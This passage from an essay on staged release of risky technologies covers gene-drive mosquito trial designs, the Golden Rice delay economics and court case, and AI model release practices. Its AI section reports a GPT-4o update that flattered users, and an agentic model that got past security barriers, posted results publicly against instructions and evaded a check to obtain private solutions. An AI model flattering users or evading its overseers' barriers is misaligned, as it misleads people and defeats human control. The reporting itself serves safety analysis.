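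A self-limiting strain is fertile but has no working drive. Its conversion rate is zero, so the formula reduces to q' = q, and the inserted gene does not spread. If carriers have 10 per cent fewer offspring, the gene's share halves about every seven generations. James and colleagues think such a strain could be well used to answer specific questions about how the inserted genes behave in the environment, to test whether they block local malaria parasites, and to give staff practice at containment, since many breaches come from human error. They also warn that this step would take considerable time and money, and that no self-limiting strain can have exactly the same environmental effects as the version that spreads. They knew of no modelling in which self-limiting designs had an appreciable effect on malaria across sub-Saharan Africa.

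Other designs spread only when the inserted gene is above a threshold frequency. Suppose that mosquitoes with one copy of the gene leave half as many offspring as wild ones, and those with two copies leave 80 per cent as many. While the gene is rare, almost all copies are in mosquitoes with only one, so it declines. Once its frequency exceeds 62.5 per cent, the wild version is at the greater disadvantage, and the inserted gene takes over. A few migrants could not establish it in the next valley. Releasing enough wild mosquitoes could push it back below the threshold, but both releases would have to be very large.

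A drive can also fade. In a split drive, researchers put the gene for the cutting enzyme elsewhere in the genome, where it is inherited normally. The other part can spread only in mosquitoes that have the enzyme. Once the two parts have mixed through the population and only 1 per cent of mosquitoes carry the enzyme, the driven part becomes about 1 per cent more common each generation, instead of 95 per cent. The National Academies describe the split mainly as a safeguard for laboratories, and mention a remote possibility of the parts recombining into a full drive. They also describe drives that pair a toxin with immunity to it and could self-destruct over time or when someone adds a chemical.

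Islands limit the spread of a gene drive without any change to its design, and the National Academies consider them an ideal setting for early field research. But the rabbit virus crossed four kilometres of sea in only a few weeks, and mosquitoes can travel in boats. If one mosquito carrying the drive could start an invasion, a test island has to be remote as well as small, and a remote island may have few of the species that matter on the mainland.

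The last option is a second drive that overwrites the first. By 2016 researchers had demonstrated such a reversal drive only in the laboratory. Even if it restored the original gene, it would leave Cas9 and a guide in the genome, where they could cause further cuts. It would also have to catch up with the first drive, and it could not bring back a population that had died out. Breeders could keep wild mosquitoes in captivity to restock the population, but any drive surviving in the wild would spread through the released mosquitoes too.

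| Design | What a field trial could show about a self-sustaining drive | What it would leave unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Sterile males | How released males survive, disperse and mate, and how well staff manage a release | Anything that depends on inheritance |
| Self-limiting strain | How the inserted genes affect wild-born mosquitoes and local parasites | How the drive spreads, and its effects over large areas and many years |
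| High-threshold drive | What happens locally when most mosquitoes carry the trait | Whether a few escaped carriers could start an invasion |
| Fading drive | How often conversion succeeds in the wild and how soon resistance appears | What happens after many more generations |
| Full drive on an island | How the drive spreads and whether it reduces mosquitoes there | Effects on mainland species, and how it moves between large populations |
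| Reversal drive | Whether a second drive can replace the first | Whether the ecosystem recovers |

A fading drive seems the best compromise for learning about resistance, and a self-limiting strain for testing the inserted genes. The reversal drive is limited as a safety measure because researchers can fully test it only by releasing the drive it is supposed to recall.

### Burkina Faso stops a release without a drive

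Target Malaria, a non-profit research consortium, planned to work up to a gene drive in steps. In 2019 it made a single, very small release of genetically modified sterile males in Burkina Faso. This was the first release of genetically modified mosquitoes in Africa, according to *Entomological lessons from the first release of genetically modified mosquitoes in Africa*. Alliance for Science says the purpose was to build local capacity for later trials.

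The next step used "male bias" mosquitoes, which produce mostly sons but have no gene drive. In July 2025 the national biosafety and environmental agencies and a health ethics committee approved a controlled release, and Target Malaria says the communities at the field sites agreed. On 11 August the team released 16,000 males in the village of Souroukoudingan (ISAAA's *Burkina Faso Suspends Field Trials of GM Mosquito* (2025)). A week later the authorities told the team to suspend all work and sealed the facilities. On 22 August the research ministry announced that it had ended the project and would destroy the remaining samples (APAnews' *Burkina Faso ends flagship malaria project*).

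A coalition of Burkinabè civil society groups had strongly criticised the release. In *After 'humiliating' raid, Burkina Faso halts 'gene drive' project to fight malaria*, Kupferschmidt (2025) reports that a disinformation campaign preceded a government raid on the laboratory, and that the government cited a lack of public support. Target Malaria (2025) said it had worked in compliance with national law for 13 years.

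Years of small steps, permits and village meetings secured consent that lasted less than a week after the release. A government that changes its mind so quickly needs a technology it can stop. It could stop this one because the inserted genes had no means of spreading. If the 16,000 males had carried a self-sustaining drive, sealing the laboratory would have made little difference. Because of the halt, the safest kind of trial probably produced little of the evidence needed to judge the next one.

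Research has moved ahead elsewhere. Scientists in Tanzania have built a gene-drive mosquito in the laboratory, according to GeneBites' *Decoding Life* (2026). At a national health research conference in Arusha, Dickson Lwetoijera of the Ifakara Health Institute said the aim was to modify mosquitoes so they could no longer carry or transmit the malaria parasite (allAfrica's *Tanzanian Researchers Adopt Gene Drive Technology As a Promising Tool Against Malaria* (2026)). Researchers have also planned a field evaluation of genetically modified mosquitoes in Djibouti to inform larger studies (LSHTM's *New study to evaluate genetically modified mosquitoes for malaria control in Djibouti*).

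International rules are still being developed. An expert group has worked on voluntary guidance for assessing the risks of gene-drive mosquitoes under the Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on moving modified organisms between countries (Convention on Biological Diversity's *Report of the Ad Hoc Technical Expert Group on Risk Assessment* (2024)). In November 2026, the news site SciDev.Net described gene-drive research as "nearing Africa" and asked who would control its risks and rules (*Malaria control*).

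### The vote on a moratorium

On 14 October 2025, at a congress in Abu Dhabi, members of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), who include governments, charities and Indigenous peoples' organisations, adopted a policy on synthetic biology, which includes gene drives. The policy calls for case-by-case decisions and for the free, prior and informed consent of Indigenous peoples and local communities. IUCN (2025) says the policy neither supports nor opposes the technology. The next day, members narrowly rejected a moratorium on genetically engineering wild species, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 9–15 October 2025* (2025).

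Revive & Restore's *Innovation wins IUCN rejects moratorium adopts balanced synthetic biology framework* reports 88 per cent support for IUCN's synthetic biology policy. The group favours using biotechnology in conservation. *IUCN votes on gene editing in conservation* (2025), from GMWatch, an opposing group, says the proposed moratorium failed by a single vote. Neither decision binds any government.

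The moratorium's sponsors, led by the French pollinator charity POLLINIS, argued in IUCN's *A moratorium on genetically engineering wild species in natural ecosystems* that nobody can recall a gene drive once it is released and that its effects would cross borders, where liability rules are weak. They also considered case-by-case assessment inadequate, because studying a single modified organism does not reveal how it will affect a complex ecosystem. Dana Perls of Friends of the Earth told Grist that there was no evidence that such releases could be safe.

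Perls has a point about the evidence, but a moratorium would make some of it harder to get. One version of the motion, IUCN's *Moratorium on genetically engineering wild species in natural ecosystems* (2025), would have had members consider only products without modified wild organisms "capable of replication and transmission in natural ecosystems". Sterile males would meet that condition. Read literally, though, it would exclude fertile self-limiting strains as well as full drives, and those strains are among the better ways to learn about a drive without releasing one. A moratorium limited to self-sustaining drives would address most of the sponsors' objections about recall and still allow that research.

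### Consent and the cost of delay

The problem of consent is harder to solve by design. Villagers at a trial site and their government can agree to a release, but a drive that works would reach people in other countries who were never asked. James and colleagues expect the technology to cross borders and recommend an independent, public assessment of all the risks, including social and economic ones. An agreement among all the countries in a species' range would be fairer than approval by one, but it would let a single government block a measure that might save lives in all the others.

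The main argument against waiting is the number of people malaria kills, which WHO estimates at 610,000 in 2024. Africa bears 95 per cent of the burden. The mosquito biologist Fredros Okumu argues in Think Global Health's *As Malaria Spreads, Africa Needs Data on Gene-Edited Mosquitos* that African countries should test gene drives themselves rather than reject them because of rumours. He points to mosquitoes that survive insecticides, parasites that are becoming less sensitive to drugs, and rising case numbers in countries such as Ethiopia and Madagascar.

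Existing tools can still achieve a lot. Burkina Faso's reported malaria deaths fell from around 3,500 in 2024 to just under 2,000 in 2025, according to allAfrica's *Burkina Faso Records Dramatic Drop in Malaria Burden* (2026). Okumu reports that malaria programmes worldwide received only $3.9 billion of the $9.3 billion they needed in 2024. More money for nets, drugs and vaccines would save lives now and reduce the harm done by spending longer testing a drive. But delay would still do harm in places where those tools are failing.

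The rule from the two-period maize example applies roughly here: waiting is worthwhile if the expected loss it avoids is larger than the benefit it forgoes. Suppose that a drive would prevent a tenth of malaria deaths, or 61,000 a year, but has a one-in-20 chance of causing lasting harm. If another year of laboratory work would detect half of such harms, waiting is worthwhile only if the harm would be at least as bad as about 2.4 million deaths. If the chance of harm is one in five, that threshold falls to 610,000.

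All these numbers except the death toll are invented, and the drive would save far fewer people if mosquitoes evolved resistance to it early. The numbers still illustrate that the value of a delay depends on what researchers do with it. If nobody used the year to run the cage experiments, survey the related species or negotiate with neighbouring countries, the delay would lead to as many deaths and researchers would learn almost nothing.

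## Golden Rice and the cost of waiting

The example of delaying a gene drive for malaria relied mostly on invented numbers. For Golden Rice, a genetically modified rice meant to prevent vitamin A deficiency, economists have estimated the cost of delay from health data. Some children who lack vitamin A go blind or die, and approving the rice later cannot undo that. A government that fears releasing the rice will do lasting harm therefore has to weigh that risk against the lasting harm from waiting.

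### What Golden Rice was designed to do

*The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014) reports that more than 125 million children under five are deficient in vitamin A. Between 250,000 and 500,000 of them go blind each year, and more than half of those die within a year of losing their sight. The deficiency also weakens the immune system, which makes common childhood infections more dangerous.

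The body can make vitamin A from beta-carotene. Rice plants produce beta-carotene in their leaves but not in the part of the grain that people eat. Researchers inserted genes that switch production back on in the grain, which turns it yellow. They had a prototype in 1999 and later bred lines with much more beta-carotene. Versions contain between 1.6 and 35 micrograms per gram. The breeders aimed to supply a day's vitamin A in 100 to 200 grams of rice, about what a child eats daily in countries such as India and Bangladesh.

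Greenpeace argued in 2005 that a two-year-old would need to eat about three kilograms of the rice a day, assuming the child got vitamin A from nothing else. Opponents also argued that cheaper remedies existed and that the rice was a way to win acceptance for other modified crops.

### A feared cost and an unknown date

Wesseler and Zilberman model a government that knows the benefits and ordinary costs of Golden Rice but fears a further, irreversible cost. They don't specify this cost, which could be environmental damage or the political damage from angering opponents. The government will find out whether the fear is justified, but it doesn't know when. The answer arrives at a constant hazard rate, h, so the expected wait is 1/h. If h is 0.1 per year, the government has roughly a one-in-ten chance of an answer each year and an expected wait of ten years.

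Let N be the present value of the benefits minus the ordinary costs, G the feared cost, q the probability that the fear proves unfounded, and μ the discount rate. Immediate release is worth N − G. A government that waits will release the rice only if the fear proves unfounded, and will then receive N on the date of the answer. A dollar paid on that uncertain date is worth, on average,

∫ e^(−μt) × he^(−ht) dt = h/(μ + h)

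today. Waiting is therefore worth qNh/(μ + h), and immediate release is better if G is below

G* = N × (μ + (1 − q)h)/(μ + h).

For India, Wesseler and Zilberman measure the benefits in disability-adjusted life years, which combine years lost to early death with years lived in poor health. They value each at only $500 and use a pessimistic estimate of the rice's impact. About 74 per cent of the benefit is irreversible, meaning it comes from preventing child deaths, blindness and scarred corneas. The rest comes from preventing illnesses a child can recover from.

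These benefits are worth $2.78 billion. A publicity campaign and extra breeding work would cost $20 million, which leaves an N of $2.76 billion. With a discount rate of 3 per cent, an even chance that the fear is unfounded and an expected wait of ten years, the threshold G* is $1.7 billion. Under optimistic assumptions about the rice's impact, the threshold rises to $11.6 billion.

Wesseler and Zilberman convert the $1.7 billion into at least $199 million a year and treat it as a measure of the opposition's economic power. The yearly figure is easy to misread because it spreads the cost over ten years, while the benefits continue indefinitely. When both are spread over that indefinite period, the benefits average about $82 million a year and the feared cost about $50 million.

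They also estimate that India lost about 1.4 million life years, or 2 million without discounting, because of the ten-year delay from 2002 to 2012. The country loses about 2.3 million life years to vitamin A deficiency every year, so even by this estimate the rice would prevent only about a tenth of the loss.

Dividing benefits into reversible and irreversible does not affect the threshold, because this model adds both kinds into N. The MISTIC formula, by contrast, applies the hurdle rate only to reversible benefits. Delay matters in this model because each year of waiting forgoes a year of benefits, both irreversible ones, such as sparing a child blindness, and reversible ones, such as sparing a child a bout of diarrhoea.

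### How the threshold moves with the expected wait

The formula is flawed because it counts the whole feared cost against immediate release, although the cost is real only with probability 1 − q. If the government confirmed a cost of $1.7 billion, the rice's benefits would still exceed that cost by $1.07 billion. The government would therefore release the rice anyway, and would have had no reason to wait for confirmation.

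The result makes sense if G is read as an average. An average cost of $1.7 billion equals a fifty-fifty chance of losing $3.4 billion, which is large enough to rule out release if confirmed. If the government is 90 per cent sure that the fear is unfounded, the published formula lowers the threshold to $0.84 billion. As an average, this equals a one-in-ten chance of losing $8.4 billion, so greater confidence makes delay harder to justify. If G were the loss itself, the lower threshold would oddly imply that greater confidence made delay easier to justify.

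The table keeps the even chance that the fear is unfounded and changes only the hazard rate.

| Expected wait for an answer | Hazard rate (h) | Average feared cost that justifies waiting | The same cost if confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 | $1.42 billion | $2.84 billion |
| 2 years | 0.5 | $1.46 billion | $2.92 billion |
| 5 years | 0.2 | $1.56 billion | $3.12 billion |
| 10 years | 0.1 | $1.70 billion | $3.39 billion |
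| 20 years | 0.05 | $1.90 billion | $3.79 billion |
| 50 years | 0.02 | $2.21 billion | $4.41 billion |
| No answer ever | 0 | $2.76 billion | $5.53 billion |

When an answer is expected soon, little is lost by waiting for it, so a smaller fear can justify the delay. Wesseler and Zilberman conclude that opponents gain most by raising doubts shortly before a decision. But a new doubt that would take years to investigate lowers the hazard rate, which weakens the case for waiting in their model. Such a doubt helps opponents only if it also makes the harm seem more likely or larger.

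A constant hazard rate also means that waiting longer doesn't change how much more time a government expects to wait. If it expected a ten-year wait at the start, it still expects to wait ten more years after ten years without an answer. Wesseler and Zilberman leave hazard rates that change over time to later research.

### What the estimate takes for granted

Wesseler and Zilberman inferred the feared cost of $1.7 billion from the delay. They calculated how large the feared cost had to be for waiting to make sense to a government that otherwise weighed costs and benefits as their model assumes. The calculation cannot show that India's government had such a fear, or that opponents caused it. The inference also fails if the rice was not ready, because the government would not have been choosing to wait.

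The model also assumes that the government will learn the rice's risks whether or not anyone grows it. This is plausible for risks that a laboratory can test, such as toxicity. If the government can learn only by release, the last row of the table applies, and waiting makes sense only if the average feared cost exceeds the entire net benefit. A small trial might be better than either full release or waiting, but the model omits this option.

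Finally, the benefits depend on at-risk children eating the rice. *Golden Rice and technology adoption theory* (Glover, Kim and Stone, 2020) points out that many of these children's families do not grow rice, or are unlikely to adopt the varieties that carry the new trait. Stone and Glover interviewed and surveyed more than 115 Philippine rice farmers and saw no clear way for the rice to reach poor children once it was approved, according to WashU's *No clear path for Golden Rice to reach consumers*. If the rice gave only a tenth of the assumed benefit in India, the loss from ten years' delay would fall to about 140,000 life years and the threshold to about $160 million.

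### Was the rice ready?

The strongest challenge to the figure of 1.4 million life years concerns its starting date of 2002. *Disembedding grain* (Stone and Glover, 2016), by an anthropologist and a development researcher, describes the breeding work at the International Rice Research Institute (IRRI) in the Philippines. The first seeds reached IRRI in January 2001, in a type of rice grown in the United States. Breeders then had to cross the trait into varieties that suited Philippine farms.

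By 2008 IRRI was running confined field trials of nine different insertions of the new genes. From 2011 to 2013 it tested the most promising one, called GR2R, with the Philippine Rice Research Institute (PhilRice). More than 14 years after the work began, the best varieties still yielded less than otherwise identical rice without the trait. Stone and Glover concluded that the rice was not ready, regardless of what Greenpeace did. They added that no release was expected in India either.

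Wesseler and Zilberman (2016), in *Golden Rice*, replied that they had based the 2002 date on what experienced breeders and genetic engineers expected. They also argued that regulation had slowed the breeding itself. Regulators approve each insertion separately, and each approval is expensive, so developers commit to one insertion early and cross it into variety after variety. Without that expense, they could have developed many insertions in parallel and kept the best.

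The reply is partly persuasive, because choosing the wrong insertion causes less delay if others are well advanced. The rice that the Philippines eventually approved carries a different insertion, GR2E, from the one that looked most promising in 2011. But the reply does not justify the 2002 date, since breeders' forecasts are often optimistic and parallel work would still have taken years. The loss from further delay up to 2012 falls from 1.4 million life years to about 660,000 if breeding alone would have lasted until 2007, and to zero if it would have lasted until 2012.

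Other remedies also reduced the potential benefit of Golden Rice, at least in the Philippines. The share of children there with vitamin A deficiency fell from 40.1 per cent in 2003 to 15.2 per cent in 2008. Stone and Glover attribute the fall to supplements, nutrition education and a law on fortifying common foods. Wesseler and Zilberman answered that they had chosen India because the deficiency was likely to last longer there. That is a fair defence, but it means the two sides' best evidence comes from different countries.

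### Approval and revocation in the Philippines

PhilRice and IRRI applied in February 2017 for permission to run field trials and to sell the rice as food. Food regulators in Australia and New Zealand, Canada and the United States cleared it in 2018, according to PhilRice. The Philippine Bureau of Plant Industry allowed a field trial in May 2019 and cleared the rice as food that December.

In July 2021, the Philippines became the first country to let farmers grow Golden Rice commercially. The Department of Agriculture authorised planting in 17 pilot areas, according to Bautista's *CA stops GMO production*, and the variety, Malusog 1, entered the national register in 2022. PhilRice said the rice could double the vitamin A intake of children in the poorest 40 per cent of households.

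In October 2022 the farmers' network MASIPAG, Greenpeace and others petitioned the Supreme Court to stop both Golden Rice and an insect-resistant Bt eggplant. The court issued a writ of kalikasan, a remedy that protects the constitutional right to a healthy environment, and sent the case to the Court of Appeals to hear the evidence. On 17 April 2024 the Court of Appeals revoked the permits for both crops and ordered their developers to stop commercial propagation.

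The judges applied the precautionary principle. Under Philippine court rules, it requires action against threats of serious and irreversible environmental damage that are scientifically plausible but uncertain. The judges found no consensus on the safety of either crop, and put the burden of proof on those who wanted to change the status quo. They acknowledged that the field trials were meant to reveal risks, but held that the crops' overall safety was still unknown.

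The court considered irreversible harm only from release. If it had also weighed the deaths that delay might cause, it could still have ruled against the rice, but it would have needed some view of how likely and how large the feared damage was. The court also set a standard that may be impossible to meet. If no trial can provide what it called "full scientific certainty", the hazard rate is effectively zero and waiting will never produce an answer.

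The court's criticism of monitoring was better founded, because regulators learn little about harm from even a carefully limited planting unless they actively monitor it. An official had testified that new information from a consumer would trigger a review of a permit. The court objected that regulators were waiting for developers or the public to report problems instead of looking for them, and ordered the agencies to submit stronger procedures for risk assessment and monitoring.

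The earlier case on Bt eggplant shows how a precautionary ruling can block the research that would address the concerns behind it. According to the Philippine Court of Appeals (2024), the Supreme Court permanently banned the eggplant's field trials in December 2015. It also suspended new applications for any genetically modified organism, including for contained use, until the government wrote new rules. In July 2016 the Supreme Court set that judgment aside because the trials had already ended, and warned that ruling on the merits could needlessly delay further research and testing.

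By November 2024, PhilRice had asked the Supreme Court to reverse the Golden Rice ruling (Arcalas, 2024, *Lift ban on Golden Rice, High Court urged*). In December 2025 the court was still reviewing the case, the ban remained in force and supporting government projects had stopped (Manila Bulletin, 2025, *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo*). Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (2026) refers to Supreme Court rulings in the Golden Rice and eggplant cases, but does not date them or mention any decision on the appeal.

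In April 2026, regulators approved another modified rice from PhilRice and IRRI for commercial growing, according to ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026). This rice, HIZ039, has extra iron and zinc. MASIPAG wants the government to suspend it and publish the safety documents.

### What the years of waiting taught

The clearest gain in knowledge about risk came from the food-safety reviews of 2018 and 2019. But that knowledge came from laboratory work, much of which researchers could have done earlier. In 2024, 25 years after the prototype, the Court of Appeals heard experts who still disagreed about lasting environmental harm.

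People learned more about the benefits. Breeders discovered how hard it was to put the trait into a high-yielding variety, and they raised beta-carotene well above the prototype's level. Rice planted in 2002 would probably have been a weaker product, so delay had an advantage that the India model leaves out. Supplements and fortified food also worked better in the Philippines than many supporters of the rice had expected. Even so, when PhilRice responded to the 2024 ruling, it put the deficiency rate there among children under six above 15 per cent.

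Whether the rice would improve the health of children deficient in vitamin A remained uncertain. Stone and Glover note that researchers had tested it only on well-nourished people. The body needs fat to absorb vitamin A, and undernourished children often eat little fat and have gut parasites that hinder absorption. Wesseler and Zilberman cited a 2012 trial in which the rice gave children vitamin A as effectively as pure beta-carotene in oil. But the children in that trial ate balanced meals with plenty of fat, and the journal retracted the study in 2015 over breaches of ethical procedure.

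Storage was another open question, because beta-carotene breaks down in air, light and heat. In 2019 opponents cited an Indian study to the health department, saying it had found that the rice contained negligible beta-carotene and lost it quickly. They added that farmers would have to vacuum-pack unmilled rice to slow the loss. Researchers could measure the loss by storing rice from a small plot in ordinary village conditions.

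Answering other questions requires people to buy and eat the rice. In a survey of 333 Filipino adults, willingness to eat it depended most on access to reliable information and confidence that shops would stock it, according to ISAAA's *Building Public Trust and Improving Market Access Could Strengthen Golden Rice Acceptance* (2026). What adults say they would eat is weak evidence of what poor families would feed their children. The 17 pilot areas could have provided better evidence if researchers had tracked who ate the harvest and measured the children's vitamin A levels.

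## Releasing AI models to learn their hazards

A company that runs an AI model on its own computers can record every request and switch the model off the same day if something goes wrong, whereas researchers who want to know which children eat Golden Rice have to visit villages and ask. These abilities seem to make AI well suited to staged release. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its version "iterative deployment". It releases models in steps, watches how people use them, and applies what it learns to the next model.

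However, some developers publish a model's parameters, or weights, for anyone to download. These numbers make up most of the model and determine how it turns an input into an output. The developer of such an open-weight model cannot recall the copies.

### The argument for learning from users

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company once expected artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human-level abilities across most tasks) to arrive in a sudden jump. On that view, developers could only practise for the jump by treating existing models with more caution than their abilities seemed to require. OpenAI now expects a series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the last. If so, developers can learn from each system how to make the next one safe, and the public has time to adapt.

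OpenAI's evidence comes partly from GPT-3, a language model that it opened to outside developers in June 2020. The company reported that deployment had taught it far more about safety and misuse than research alone could have, and that misuse often differed from what it had feared most. For example, it had worried about political disinformation, but it also found people using the model to advertise dubious medical products. Release can reveal such misuse because a developer cannot predict everything that outside users will try.

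The argument depends on each model being a good guide to the next. If a dangerous ability appears suddenly, experience with earlier models may give little warning. OpenAI acknowledges that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. It also lists irrecoverable loss among the possible harms of AI, and developers cannot correct such a loss in the next version.

Laboratory tests can also find many harms before release. For example, a model's ability to help someone attack a computer network depends mostly on the model, so testers can measure it beforehand. In the earlier example, a trial that might escape was better than a laboratory test only if the trial was less likely to escape than the test was to miss the harm. By that comparison, laboratory tests are better for dangerous technical skills, and a small release is better for harms that depend on what users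 do, provided the developer can contain the release.

OpenAI accepts part of this objection. The company says that if a model's risks become unacceptable, it may test the model in secure settings, limit access to trusted users, or release tools that the model has developed instead of the model itself.

### GPT-2 in four sizes

OpenAI tried staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that continued whatever text a user gave it. In February it published a version with 124 million parameters and held back larger ones because it feared people would use them to produce fake news and spam. It then released versions with 355 million parameters in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November.

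All four GPT-2 models were open-weight, so each release was irreversible, but publishing a smaller model did not release the larger ones. The staged release was like planting a crop that persists where farmers sow it but does not spread to land they left unplanted.

During those nine months, researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found the model's writing. The average score was 6.07 out of 10 for the version with 355 million parameters, 6.72 for the one with 774 million and 6.91 for the largest. OpenAI gave the small difference between the last two as a reason to publish the largest. Another group showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda by training it further on chosen examples. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95 per cent of the largest model's text, and reported no strong evidence of misuse.

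Researchers could have learned most of this in the laboratory, with private access to the models. OpenAI did have to release the models to find that no misuse was visible, but this was weak evidence of safety because it could not see what people did with downloaded copies. The delay also gave OpenAI less control than it seemed to. In August 2019, two recent graduates published their own replica of the largest version, more than two months before its official release. New Zealand similarly lost its choice about whether to release the rabbit virus.

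OpenAI now attributes its caution over GPT-2 to the old belief in a sudden jump. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who worked on the release, disputes this. He argues that the caution was justified at the time and "100% consistent" with iterative deployment. He is right that releasing the model's four sizes one at a time was iterative. The apparent lack of harm afterwards does not show that the caution was excessive, because a precaution can be justified even if the harm it guards against never occurs.

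### The flattering version of GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used every week. The new version flattered users excessively. It praised poor ideas, endorsed users' doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April and finished within about a day.

The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests before release, and the small share of users given early access seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the other results were good. None of the release tests measured flattery, and user ratings were a poor substitute because people may well give high marks to a model that flatters them. OpenAI later concluded that the update had put more weight on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, which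 probably weakened the influence that had kept flattery in check.

The small trial exposed real users to the harm without looking for it, like a crop trial that measures only yield. GPT-4o's flattery is also not a good example of a harm that only release could reveal, because researchers had been measuring flattery in language models for years. OpenAI could have made a flattery test a condition of release, and did so afterwards. The company did learn from general use how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which made flattery more dangerous than the company had assumed.

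Recall worked well, but it could not undo decisions that people had already made with the model's encouragement. Nobody knows how many there were, since people mostly made them away from the computer. Later that year, users' attachment to GPT-4o also made the model hard to retire, although OpenAI could still switch it off at any time. When the company replaced it with GPT-5 in August, so many users objected that it restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days.

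### Testing gpt-oss before publishing it

OpenAI could not have corrected an open-weight model in the same way. Its safety document advises that, before sharing weights, a developer should consider a reasonable range of ways someone malicious could modify them. In August 2025 the company published two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, after its researchers tried to make the larger one as dangerous as they could.

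OpenAI first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing harmful requests. It then fine-tuned one version for hazardous tasks in biology, with access to a web browser, and another for hacking exercises. Both versions did worse than o3, a model that OpenAI ran only on its own computers and had judged to be below its "High" risk threshold in both fields. The biology version was slightly better at biology than other open-weight models, but OpenAI judged that releasing gpt-oss would not substantially advance what such models could do.

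This is the clearest case of a developer learning a model's hazards in the laboratory instead of by releasing it. OpenAI could find out what a malicious user could make the model do without publishing it, because its staff had more skill and computing power than most such users. But the result applies only to the methods available in 2025, and people can modify the same weights years later with better methods. Judging the model against other open-weight models also allows small increases in danger to add up. If each new model is 5 per cent more dangerous than the last, ten releases raise the danger by 63 per cent.

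### When the first users are the developer's own staff

More recent models can act as agents, carrying out tasks on computers with little supervision. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one that could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. The company gave some employees access and monitored the results.

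Earlier models had usually stopped when they met a security barrier, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In one case, it was told to report results only on an internal messaging service, but it found a weakness in the barrier and also posted the results on a public website. In another, it evaded a security check while trying to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. OpenAI's existing tests had not captured such behaviour, partly because they were designed for models that worked for shorter periods.

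OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the incidents, and trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks. It also added a monitoring system that examined the whole sequence of actions, because each step could look acceptable on its own. The system could stop the work to alert the user. When OpenAI recreated some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. The company then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion in the first several weeks.

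This is good evidence for iterative deployment, since a small, monitored release exposed a problem early enough for the developer to correct it. But the test of the correction covered only a small set of situations that OpenAI already knew about, so it is weak evidence that the correction would prevent forms of misbehaviour that nobody has seen yet.

Even this small release had an effect that OpenAI could not reverse. The results posted on the public website described a faster way to train a small language model in an open competition. OpenAI removed the post quickly, but other competitors had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it, including one from a model made by Anthropic, a rival company. The information was harmless, but people could have copied something dangerous just as fast.

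Van de Poel's conditions for an acceptable experiment include informing the people exposed and letting them withdraw. A developer can do neither if an agent gets past its barriers and reaches people nobody expected it to affect.

### Safeguarded, restricted and internal models

Anthropic has released its strongest models in stages, limiting who may use their most dangerous abilities. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the company at first thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for its Mythos model, and gave only a handful of organisations access. Less than three months later, in June, it released a version called Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards against hacking and sensitive biological requests.

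Anthropic still used this arrangement in November. Its *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a model that any paying customer can use, but that passes many questions about cybersecurity and biology to less capable models. Security teams can apply to use Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model, for work that Fable's safeguards would block. Biology researchers can also apply for looser restrictions. By default, Anthropic keeps Fable users' data for 30 days to monitor safety.

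The developer of an AI model can learn from millions of ordinary users while restricting some abilities to a few. A seed company, by contrast, could not sell maize that survives a weedkiller only in approved farmers' fields. General use also helps the developer adjust the model's safeguards. Anthropic changed Fable 5's biology safeguards after they had blocked too many harmless questions. But if someone finds a way past a safeguard, the dangerous abilities may become available to every user at once.

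Anthropic itself has doubts about its safeguards. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company paused general releases of its most capable new models until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse, which delayed some launches.

Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely. They were debating whether to keep future models for internal use, offer outsiders only narrower products, or stop training more powerful models. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

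Anthropic is right about this, because an internal model can still act on computers, as OpenAI's did when it posted on a public website. Thieves may also copy its weights, and its discoveries affect the outside world. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that unreleased Anthropic models found a new way to attack the mathematics behind recent encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but it alarmed cryptographers enough that they formed an emergency review group. Internal use keeps the model away from malicious customers, but the developer learns less about how the public would use it, and outsiders find it harder to check what the developer has learned.

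### How far models resemble organisms

Like gene-drive mosquitoes, open-weight models can spread widely from a small release, because anyone who downloads one can copy it for others. Developers can still limit what spreads by holding back larger models, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, because nobody can recover a large model from a small one. A model kept on the developer's own computers is more like a crop that the regulator can recall completely. Gans found that learning favours a wide early release when complete recall is possible, but he assumed that recall also ends the harm, and GPT-4o showed that it may not.

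Some harms become visible only at scale. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in one conversation in ten million. A test of 100,000 conversations has about a 1 per cent chance of finding even one case, but if users start 100 million conversations a day, about ten will contain such advice. The developer may still not notice these cases unless it knows what to look for or users report them.

Other harms take time to appear. A student who relies on a model for homework may learn less without anyone noticing until years later, and a company may discover only after the model fails that its staff can no longer do a job unaided. A few weeks without problems provide little evidence about such effects, just as one season could not show whether weeds would become resistant. Safeguards may also become less effective as people find ways around them and share them. Insects evolve resistance to Bt toxins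 in a similar way, but a developer can change a safeguard the next day.

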